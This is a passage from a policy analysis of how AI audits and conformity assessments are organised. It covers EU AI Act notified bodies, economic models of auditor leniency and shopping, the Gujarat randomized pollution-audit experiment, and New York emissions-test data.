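Harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical detail. For instance, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can describe how to measure it. Providers do not have to follow the standards, but the presumption of compliance gives them a reason to. A precise standard leaves the checker less room for leniency because fewer points are open to interpretation. A standard that mostly requires documented procedures would limit leniency much less.

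In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two organisations missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

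This one standard probably does not give the stadium provider a choice of procedure, because it covers how a company organises its work, whereas Article 43 refers to standards for the requirements on the AI system itself. Biometric providers will need a notified body until those standards exist or the Commission issues common specifications in their place. A provider that applies them in full may then assess itself. Demand for outside checks of biometric systems is therefore higher during the delay and will fall once the standards are finished.

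One argument for this design is that a provider working to a detailed standard has less discretion, so an outside check may add less. But the provider also judges whether it has followed the standard, and the standard would not make the stadium software less intrusive.

### What changed in July 2026

None of these procedures is compulsory yet. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027. The regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities and assessment arrangements. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the availability of standards, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. The legislators fixed the dates instead, so the duties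 will begin even if the standards are not ready.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and is not calling for stricter checks. The postponement helps only if the member states use it to designate notified bodies.

The regulation is meant to make designation easier. An organisation that wants to assess products under both the AI Act and another product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, if the other law allows it. A body that works under several product laws has to apply for AI Act status only once.

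Existing notified bodies also get a temporary power to assess high-risk AI in their own sectors. The authority responsible for them must already have verified that they are independent and competent and do no consultancy work. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for full designation. A recital describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for AI in products begin, and a body still waiting for designation might be unable to do the assessments when they become compulsory.

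The new Annex XIV defines a body's competence more specifically, with codes for the product law involved, for three kinds of biometric system and for the underlying technology, such as systems that process text or images. An applicant must state which codes it wants, so a firm with experience of credit data could not simply move into video surveillance. The stadium software would presumably need a body with the codes for remote biometric identification and for images and video. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure changes the requirements that a body must meet. The codes add another variation in those requirements, but they are still a qualification standard.

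### Too few notified bodies

The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the evidence on how many bodies have AI Act status is only indirect. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, includes large certifiers such as BSI, DEKRA and DNV in its *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026). Their status under medical device law does not by itself make them notified bodies under the AI Act.

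Team-NB warned that designation can start only after the EU and the member states have adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, no body is fully designated for medical AI in December 2026, and probably few or none are for biometric systems. The public list of designated bodies that the Commission must keep will give firmer numbers.

From early 2027, less than two years would remain to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB called this challenging and predicted bottlenecks, differences between countries and a shortage of capacity towards the deadline. It added that missing standards would make each assessment more complex. Its members have an interest in stressing these problems because they would benefit from quick and simple designation, but the EU's own reasons for the postponement confirm much of Team-NB's account.

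### Whether most high-risk systems escape outside checks

The claim is largely correct for the uses in Annex III. For 22 of the annex's 25 uses, providers assess their own systems (called "internal control") unless the system also belongs to a regulated product. The annex covers software that decides who gets a loan, a university place or asylum. The other three uses are biometric, and their providers will be able to choose self-assessment once the standards exist. Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

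The claim that most systems escape outside checks is weaker for AI in products, since this route covers only products for which the law already provides an outside check. Nobody has a reliable count of the systems on each route, so the fact that most of the listed uses allow self-assessment doesn't show that most systems are self-assessed. "Escape" is also too strong, because a provider that assesses itself must meet the same requirements, and authorities can later demand its file and fine it.

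Under self-assessment, checkers can't lower their standards to win a provider's business, because the provider hires none. The provider assesses its own work, and an authority might not look at the file until something has gone wrong. The Commission can extend the notified body procedure to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. A shortage of notified bodies would therefore be a reason to keep self-assessment for hiring and credit systems.

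### Whether stricter designation would cause a bottleneck

Advocates of a performance standard need to answer the objection that it would slow designation. If too few bodies qualify, lawful products will be delayed, and legislators may postpone the checks again. The regulation of July 2026 shows that this could happen, and the EU has had similar trouble with medical devices since it tightened its rules after the breast implant scandal.

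The current shortage of notified bodies is weak evidence against strict requirements for them. The shortage arose before any authority had applied a demanding test, and its main causes seem to be late implementing rules, late standards and slow national administrations. A looser Article 31 would not have sped up any of these. Demand is also limited, because this kind of check is needed only for some biometric systems and for products that already require assessment by a notified body.

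A shortage of assessment bodies would affect the quality of checks. Bodies with plenty of work can charge more and do not need to be lenient to attract clients, but they have a reason to hurry. Governments may also be reluctant to suspend one of the few bodies available when products are already waiting for assessment.

The delay caused by a performance test would depend on when applicants take it. If every applicant had to pass before being designated, the test would lengthen the queue. Authorities could instead designate bodies on their qualifications, then test them on systems with known faults during the first year of monitoring. The first certificates would then come no later than under the present rules, and if a body missed most of the faults, the authority would have a concrete reason to investigate its competence.

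## Economic models of the market for checks

Suppose a law requires a company to have its AI system audited before release but sets no standard for the auditor. A thorough audit costs 100 and finds 90 per cent of serious faults, while a thin one costs 20 and finds 30 per cent. One system in ten has a serious fault. Both audits satisfy the law, so the company's choice depends on L, its own loss from a serious fault that the audit missed.

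The thorough audit costs 80 more than the thin one and raises the chance of catching a fault by 60 percentage points. One system in ten has a fault, so if catching it saves the company L, the extra work is worth an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × L, or 0.06L. That exceeds 80 only if L is above about 1,333. If L is 1,000, the extra work is worth 60, so the company buys the thin audit.

Now suppose the fault would do 10,000 of harm in total, of which only 1,000 falls on the company. The expected harm per system is 700 after a thin audit (0.10 × 0.70 × 10,000) and 100 after a thorough one. By choosing the thin audit, the company saves 80 but raises the expected harm by 600. This can happen without anyone lying, and the auditor may have done exactly what the contract required.

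Without any law, a company would buy the thin audit if L were between about 667 and 1,333, and the thorough one if L were higher. The mandate therefore changes behaviour only where L is below 667. Those companies all buy the thin audit, so in this example a mandate without a standard never causes anyone to buy a thorough one. The thin audit still cuts expected harm from 1,000 to 700 for a cost of 20.

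### Liability, visible quality and the cost of bad news

Liability raises L. A company that expects to pay for more than about 13 per cent of the 10,000 will choose the thorough audit even without a standard for auditors. But L depends on the expected payment, so if victims can prove their case only one time in ten, a rule of full compensation brings L back to 1,000. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a start-up with assets of 1,000 has the same reason to buy the thin audit however much harm its system could do. A legal shield for developers with certified models, like the one in early versions of California's SB 813, can also undo the effect of liability, because if any certificate brings that protection, companies do best to buy the cheapest one.

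Customers who can judge the quality of an audit can push a company toward a better one, as liability can. With L at 1,000, the company would switch to the thorough audit if customers could tell the two audits apart and would pay just over 20 more for a thoroughly audited system. Customers who would lose 2,000 from a fault would gain 120 from the better audit, so they should be willing to pay the extra amount. Customers have much less reason to pay if the harm would fall on strangers, such as the victims of a biological weapon.

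The example so far leaves out what a company loses when an auditor finds a problem. Repairs and a delayed release might cost 500. The extra work is then worth 0.06 × (L − 500), so L has to exceed about 1,833 for the thorough audit to be worth buying. If repairs and delay would cost more than L, the company would prefer the thin audit even if the thorough one were free. It might even pay extra for an auditor who finds nothing, and auditors would then compete on leniency instead of price.

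### When buyers cannot tell good auditors from bad

A company can also end up with a superficial audit it did not want. The reasoning goes back to economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on markets where only the seller knows a product's quality. As Strausz (2004) restates it in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, buyers in such a market pay a single price that reflects average quality, so sellers of good products receive less than those products are worth.

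The same reasoning applies to auditors. To a company with an L of 2,000, a thorough audit is worth 180 and a thin one 60. If the company can't tell them apart and half of all auditors are thorough, an audit is worth 120 to it on average. Auditors who do thin audits charge the same fee and keep 80 more of it, so some thorough auditors switch to thin audits. Once fewer than a third are thorough, an average audit is worth less than 100 and the remaining thorough auditors can't cover their costs. The company has enough at stake to want a thorough audit, but auditors no longer sell them.

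More liability would do little to help a company that already wants a good audit but can't recognise one. It needs information, such as published results from tests of how well auditors find known faults. Those results would have little effect on a company that can already tell good audits from superficial ones and prefers a superficial one.

Certifiers could supply the missing information, but they choose how much to reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied this choice for certifiers who learn a seller's quality. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. Sellers will pay for a pass because buyers assume the worst about the quality of anyone without one, and a low minimum lets the certifier sell to nearly everybody. Competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure,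 since the best sellers gain from a certifier who distinguishes them from adequate ones.

This is the opposite of a race to the bottom and the strongest theoretical case for letting checkers compete. But it depends on buyers who read certificates and pay more for better ones. A company that needs a certificate only to enter the market gains little from a more informative one. Under the EU AI Act, for example, certificates from notified bodies record that a system passed but don't grade it.

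### What it costs to keep a certifier honest

In Strausz's model, certifiers can sell false certificates, whereas Lizzeri's certifiers only withhold information. In each period a new producer offers one product. Its quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and consumers would pay that amount if they knew it. A certifier charges a price p and can discover the quality at cost c. It can also offer the top grade for a bribe without inspecting the product. Consumers learn the true quality after buying and never again trust a certifier who has misled them.

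If the certifier is honest, producers with a quality of at least 2p pay for certification, and the certifier earns an average of (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period. The most dangerous bribe is 1 − p. A producer whose product would sell for p without a certificate could sell it for 1 with a false one, and would pay up to the difference. The certifier stays honest if

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

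The left side is what the bribe is worth to the certifier. The factor λ is 1 for cash and lower for indirect favours such as a consulting contract. The right side is the future profit from staying honest. The factor δ is the weight the certifier gives to next period's profit compared with this period's.

If competition pushes the price down to cost, the certifier has nothing to lose by cheating. Strausz found that even the price a monopolist would normally choose can be too low. With no inspection costs and cash bribes, that price is 0.25, which keeps the certifier honest only if δ is at least 0.857. Raising the price to 0.29 lowers that threshold only to 0.854. Making bribery harder has a much larger effect. If the certifier gets only a fifth of the bribe's value, a price of 0.25 keeps it honest once δ reaches about 0.55.

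Rival certifiers each have less future business to lose, so each needs a higher price to stay honest. The lowest price compatible with honesty is therefore possible only when one certifier serves the whole market, and Strausz concluded that price competition tends towards such a monopoly. But Lizzeri's result suggests that a single certifier might reveal very little information, even if it can stay honest at the lowest price.

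Strausz also warned that the American ban on accountants selling consultancy to audit clients could backfire, because it reduces the income an honest auditor stands to lose. The same objection applies to the AI Act's rule against consultancy by notified bodies. But consultancy is also a convenient way to pay a bribe, so a ban also lowers λ, and the model alone does not determine which effect is larger.

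Reputation works in this model because consumers soon discover the truth and a distrusted certifier loses its customers. With AI, a rare but catastrophic fault may stay hidden for years. A mandate also protects a distrusted certifier, because companies still need a lawful certificate even if the public no longer believes it. California's power to remove an auditor from its register restores some of the penalty for bad work, but only if officials learn about it.

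### Shopping for a favourable result

Auditor shopping can produce misleading results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a borderline system has a 50 per cent chance of passing with each of three auditors, who judge independently. A company that can try all three and publish only the best result raises its chance of a pass to 87.5 per cent. Shopping around doesn't help the company if the system is so simple that all three auditors always agree.

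Skreta and Veldkamp used this kind of reasoning to explain inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why the upward bias appeared so late. Skreta and Veldkamp pointed to the growing complexity of the securities, arguing that even if each agency's forecast is unbiased, complex assets give issuers more reason to shop for a favorable rating. This is worrying for AI, where assessors disagree even about what to measure. The AI Act partly addresses the problem by prohibiting applicants from lodging the same application with two notified bodies.

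*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which agencies shade their ratings to win business and some investors take ratings at face value. In this model, competition among agencies can reduce efficiency, partly because it gives issuers more opportunities to shop for favorable ratings. In the working paper, Bolton and colleagues found that agencies inflate ratings more when a larger share of investors trusts them, or when the agencies expect to lose less from a damaged reputation. Statistical studies of credit ratings and vehicle smog tests provide evidence on how strong such effects are in practice.

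As a remedy, Bolton and colleagues (2009) proposed that issuers pay before the agency offers a rating and that every rating be made public. For AI, this would mean paying the auditor before it gives any hint of the result and publishing all completed audits. An auditor would then gain nothing on the current job from being lenient, though leniency might still help it win next year's contract.

### Regulatory markets

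Competition would be much less dangerous if checkers could not sell thin audits. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes such a system, developing an idea from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose among several and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that missed the required outcomes could lose its licence.

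In the opening example, a licence might require an audit that finds 80 per cent of serious faults. Auditors could then win clients only by finding cheaper ways to reach 80 per cent. Without the requirement, the same competition favours the audit that finds 30 per cent. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) places the proposal within a range of policies from complete self-governance to mandates with punitive enforcement. California's SB 813 only partly resembles the proposal, because designation under it does not depend on measured results.

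Hadfield and Clark gave the example of red-teaming for biological weapons. An expert group would license red-teaming companies if their work met a general principle, roughly that it justifies high confidence that a model does not help non-state attackers produce dangerous toxins. The group would decide what counts as "high confidence", re-examine the licensees often at first, and perhaps add numerical measures later.

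Officials can count car accidents, but they can't wait for biological attacks to learn which red team was careless. Until there are good tests on known weaknesses, the licence would depend on expert judgement of a company's methods, which is closer to a qualification standard than to a measured outcome.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledged other weaknesses. Two or three AI developers may be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. A private regulator could help its clients cheat, although its rivals would have a reason to expose it. Supervising five or ten regulators should be easier than supervising a thousand companies, but it still takes money, expertise and political will. They cited the credit rating agencies, which the law had shielded from liability for their errors, and the underfunded federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Clark works for Anthropic, which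 such a market would regulate, so it matters that under the proposal the government keeps the power to set outcomes and revoke licences.

### Paying auditors to catch unsafe companies

Governments could also pay auditors for good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such payments when the government cannot tell careful auditors from careless ones. In the model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and the companies see that choice before deciding how safe to be. In the main case, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and a careless one never does. Being careful costs the auditor 1 unit of profit.

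A bounty for every unsafe company caught seems the obvious reward, but in this model it fails. Companies behave safely when they face a careful auditor, who then has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, the auditor's profit is as follows when companies adjust to the auditor they face:

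| Payment scheme | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to all, taken back after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

In general, the payment must exceed G / (1 − d²), where G is the extra profit from being careless and d is the careless auditor's detection rate. The rate is squared because companies race in pairs and the auditor must catch both. With the figures from the opening example and equal fees, G is 80 and d is 0.30, so someone would have to fund a payment of more than about 88 per audit, which is more than the entire extra cost of a thorough audit.

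Even this scheme does not make every auditor careful. Auditors and companies in the model learn by copying more successful peers. If companies become habitually safe, whoever audits them, a careless auditor keeps the full 1.2 while a careful one nets 0.2. Auditors then become careless, and unsafe companies eventually return.

In the journal version, Bova et al. (2024) tested how far the result depends on the assumptions. Careful auditing becomes the norm if it doesn't reduce auditors' profits, but the scheme fails if careful auditing costs more than the payment. Paying 20 per cent of the money as bounties destabilises the arrangement, while 10 per cent does only slight damage. The scheme is less effective with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a drawback for frontier AI. A large enough fine for auditors who miss a disaster can drive out careless ones, but careful auditors might leave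 too if they can't be confident of avoiding the fine.

The scheme works only if the government itself monitors AI companies well enough to discover unsafe behaviour that an auditor missed. Otherwise the scheme becomes a flat payment, which gives auditors no reason to be careful. Planted faults might help, because auditors could still earn rewards for finding them when companies behave well and there are few bounties to collect.

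In Bova and colleagues' model, better auditing does not always improve social welfare. Where skipping safety work brings a large gain in speed and the risk is low, careful auditors slow companies down when moving fast would be better for society. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation, and it is the main result in their illustration with large language models. But their basic measure of social welfare is the combined payoff of the AI companies, which leaves out harm to everyone else. When they add harm to outsiders equal to about 20 per cent of the benefit of having the technology early, auditing does much better.

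The model supports the conclusion that rewarding auditors only for the faults they report can undermine good auditing, even when nobody is corrupt. It matches companies with auditors but leaves out collusion between them and does not explain how auditors compete for clients, so it does not test auditor shopping.

### Which assumptions can be checked in AI

The models give different results for competition mainly because their assumptions about four conditions differ. Outsiders can observe some of these conditions in AI markets more easily than others.

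| Condition | When a race is more likely | What outsiders can observe in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The company does both | The arrangement, but seldom the fee |
| Who bears the loss | Most of the harm falls on others | Liability rules, but not what a company expects to lose |
| Whether quality is visible | Nobody measures how many faults a checker misses | Some methods and staff lists, but rarely a detection rate |
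| Repeat business | The next contract depends on pleasing the client | Changes of auditor, where reports name them |

Repeat business can make a certifier more honest or more lenient. In Strausz's model, it keeps the certifier honest because future clients come only if the public trusts its certificates. But an auditor whose next contract depends on the same developer has a reason to be lenient. Frontier AI looks closer to the second case, since it has so few developers that losing one client could cost a specialised evaluator a large share of its income.

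How easily others can see the quality of a check probably matters most, because the other restraints depend on it. Somebody must find the fault a careless auditor missed before a court can hold the auditor liable, the public can withdraw its trust, or a government can take back a payment. The visibility of quality is also the factor outsiders know least about in AI. It is much easier to observe who chooses and pays the checker, and a government can change that directly, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

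## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court because the state government had not stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then required highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year on top of the state's own inspections, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In 2009, four economists and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, began a two-year experiment with these audits. About half the plants in two regions, chosen at random, no longer chose or paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Because the plants were chosen at random, later differences between the two groups are probably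 due to the reform.

### The system before the experiment

Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board. The qualification standards were demanding on paper. An audit team needed four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, had to be recertified every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

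Neither the board nor industry thought the audit system worked. Board officials only skimmed the audit reports because they considered the readings inaccurate. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them.

Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then roughly $200 to $300. Plants under the old system that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. But the economists estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 because it required three visits and laboratory analysis of the samples. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

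Auditors seem to have been competing on both price and leniency. An auditor who has agreed on a favourable reading with the plant beforehand can skip measuring the pollution and charge the least. The prices come from one short period, so they don't show that fees or quality had fallen over time. However, in a companion paper, the same economists found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

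### How the experiment worked

The study covered 473 plants, of which 233 entered the reformed system. The researchers assigned each of these an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. All the auditors came from firms that the board had already certified, so the reform did not change the qualification standards. It changed four other things:

- **Choice.** The plant could no longer select or dismiss its auditor.
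- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later, for the same pollutants at the same spot. The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
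- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, which measures how widely they varied. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. A perfect match scored zero. The published formula has a weakness because a reading that is too high can cancel out one that is too low.

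Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. These plants' auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

### What happened to the reports and to the pollution

These are the approximate results for all pollutants together:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
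|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, 44 per cent of readings should have shown a violation and about 15 per cent did, so the auditors' recall, the share of true violations they reported, was at most about a third. For particulates, fine matter in boiler smoke, they reported violations in 7 per cent of cases when the true share was 59 per cent, so their recall was at most 12 per cent.

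The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the old system, 73 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. An auditor inventing a number would have reason to choose one that passes without standing out. In the reformed group the share was still 39 per cent, against 14 per cent of repeat readings, so some misreporting continued.

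About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the difference. When the economists capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations.

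The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Increasing the number of checks did much less. In a parallel experiment, the board roughly doubled its own inspections of some plants, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives this result in a report to the study's funder. The researchers suggested a possible reason, which is that several steps still separated an inspection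 from the threat of a penalty.

### The same auditors under two systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it audited a plant in the reformed group, so better auditors joining the reform can't explain the result. The same firm, with the same certificate, reported differently depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would repeat its measurements, which is strong evidence against relying on qualification standards alone. A narrower comparison, which subtracts the repeat readings to allow for real differences in pollution, shows a difference in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

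The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with some repeat measurements. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, they couldn't afford to do the work.

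Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. Average payments were 21,000 rupees higher than under the old system, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have spent about 26,000 more to do the job properly. The bonuses for accuracy probably had a separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump in the other group. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it relies on timing rather than random assignment.

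The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to improve on it, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The direction of the result is indeed unsurprising. But for frontier AI, Illinois has adopted the arrangement that gulzar05 considered obviously unacceptable, in which the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The trial also measured how much false reporting could go undetected in a formally strict system.

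### Changing only who selects the auditor

A reform in Italy provides a test closer to random assignment alone. Until 2011, mayors could choose the auditors who examined their towns' budgets. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the reform introduced random assignment in each town when the current auditor's term expired, while the rest of the austerity package applied immediately. Economists could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

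Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found lasting improvements in budget surpluses and debt repayment, mostly because towns collected more tax. The effect was largest where mayors had been most likely to have a compliant auditor. It also grew with the auditors' expertise. This suggests a trade-off, because an independent outsider may know less than the person the client would have picked. The study measured only the towns' finances, whereas the Gujarat study compared audit reports with a known truth.

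Laboratory experiments can isolate the hiring decision more cleanly because the researchers set the market's rules. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) varied who could hire and fire the auditor in experimental markets and measured independence violations directly. Moving that power from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of violations, and further analysis linked fewer violations to larger total gains for the participants.

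Investors in that experiment had a stake in accurate audits. The users of an AI system, or strangers it might harm, are usually too scattered to hire an auditor, so a regulator would have to act for them. Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, tested a similar arrangement. In some of their markets a manager hired the auditor. In others an independent third party hired one at random, and the experimenters told the auditor that it was hired on the investors' behalf. Audit quality was significantly higher under the third party, and rose further when the third party took auditors' past accuracy into account. The main comparison changed both who hired the auditor and what the auditor was told, so it doesn't separate their effects. Laboratory markets also leave out much of what ties real auditors to clients, such as years of working together.

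Disclosure is a milder remedy, but *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2004) warns that publishing auditors' fees for other services could make markets less efficient if it leads investors to misjudge the auditors' independence.

### What the regulator did afterwards

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's agreement and did not take effect until January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed amount.

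3ie found that, as of 2019, officials had not introduced the second check and were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggested a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but did not adopt it.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the plant's total air emissions, five of them incorrectly, according to CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors. Some readings also disagreed with the board's own inspections and with continuous monitors. Random assignment had not ensured competent reports, and repeat measurements might have revealed the discrepancies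 earlier. These findings do not show that auditors had gone back to favouring plants, because CAG did not report whether their readings were too low, and its sample included refineries and power stations much larger than the plants in the experiment.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that call for random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also require an agency to monitor auditors' performance but don't specify repeat measurements. Other clauses refer to audits that a company itself assigns, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors for self-compliance.

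### What AI regulators could copy

Random assignment would be fairly easy to write into law. California, for instance, could draw from the organizations it designates under SB 813 if it also required developers to accept the result. The main difficulty is that few evaluators are suitable. A draw among three firms, one of which works for a competitor, has few possible outcomes, and a firm that is good at testing for cyberattacks may know nothing about biology. The state could draw separately for each kind of risk. It could also make assignments last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggested for complex audits in which the auditor first needs time to learn about the client.

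A central pool is also practical, since a regulator could collect a levy from large developers and pay the evaluators itself. That would go further than the EU's arrangement, in which the Commission picks the assessor but the provider still pays. Setting the fee would be harder than in Gujarat, where the researchers could start from the board's existing charges for sampling, because the cost of a good AI evaluation is uncertain and changes with the models.

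Repeat measurement is the hardest part to copy for AI because pollution has agreed units and standard procedures. AI is easier in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the reported tests on that copy and compare the scores, allowing for random variation in the model's answers. This would expose invented results and skipped work, the main problems in Gujarat, but not a badly designed test, because the second team would get the same reassuring score.

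The second team would need to be free to use its own methods to find those weaknesses. If it got the model to do something dangerous that the first team had reported as impossible, that would show the first team had missed it. If neither team found anything, the regulator would learn much less, since both might have missed the same fault. Tests with planted faults, like the blind samples that laboratories receive, avoid this problem.

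Regulators should not tie AI evaluators' pay to accuracy until they have trusted tests to check the results against. Auditors in Gujarat earned more for matching a trusted measurement rather than for finding violations, which avoided the problem with bounties in Bova and colleagues' model. If AI evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team whose methods were no better, the bonus would mostly reward them for using the same methods as that team.

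## Statistical studies of private inspectors and rating agencies

The Gujarat reform changed who chose and paid the auditor, but not how many auditors competed for the work. To study competition, researchers have used records from markets where the number of checkers varies by place or over time. These datasets are much larger than any experiment, but checkers choose where to set up rather than being assigned at random, and the places they choose may differ in ways that also affect the results. The researchers therefore spend most of their effort ruling out other explanations.

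### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to test cars for excess emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses records of 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these businesses from 2007 to 2010. In each test, an inspector reads the car's onboard computer, which records faults in the emissions system. Cars passed about 93 per cent of the tests.

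The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't win customers by charging less. They still want customers, because repairs bring in far more money than tests. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

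Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). The pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher with each additional rival. Per 100,000 tests, that is about 89 fewer failures out of roughly 7,000. The first rival probably had about three times this effect. They estimated that if no station had had a rival within two blocks, at least 39,000 more tests would have been failures over the four years.

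That is only about 2 per cent of all failures in the period. Earlier studies, which used an older type of test, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Nearby rivals would account for only a small part of fraud on that scale. But a station with no rival within two blocks may still compete with stations half a mile away, so the estimate probably understates the total effect of competition.

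Bennett and colleagues also calculated that the 39,000 wrongly passed cars polluted as much as a million additional cars on the road. This figure is much less reliable because it assumes that all 39,000 were among the dirtiest 1 per cent, which pollute about 20 times as much as the average car. Even at that rate, they would pollute only as much as about 780,000 average cars.

### How the researchers ruled out differences between cars

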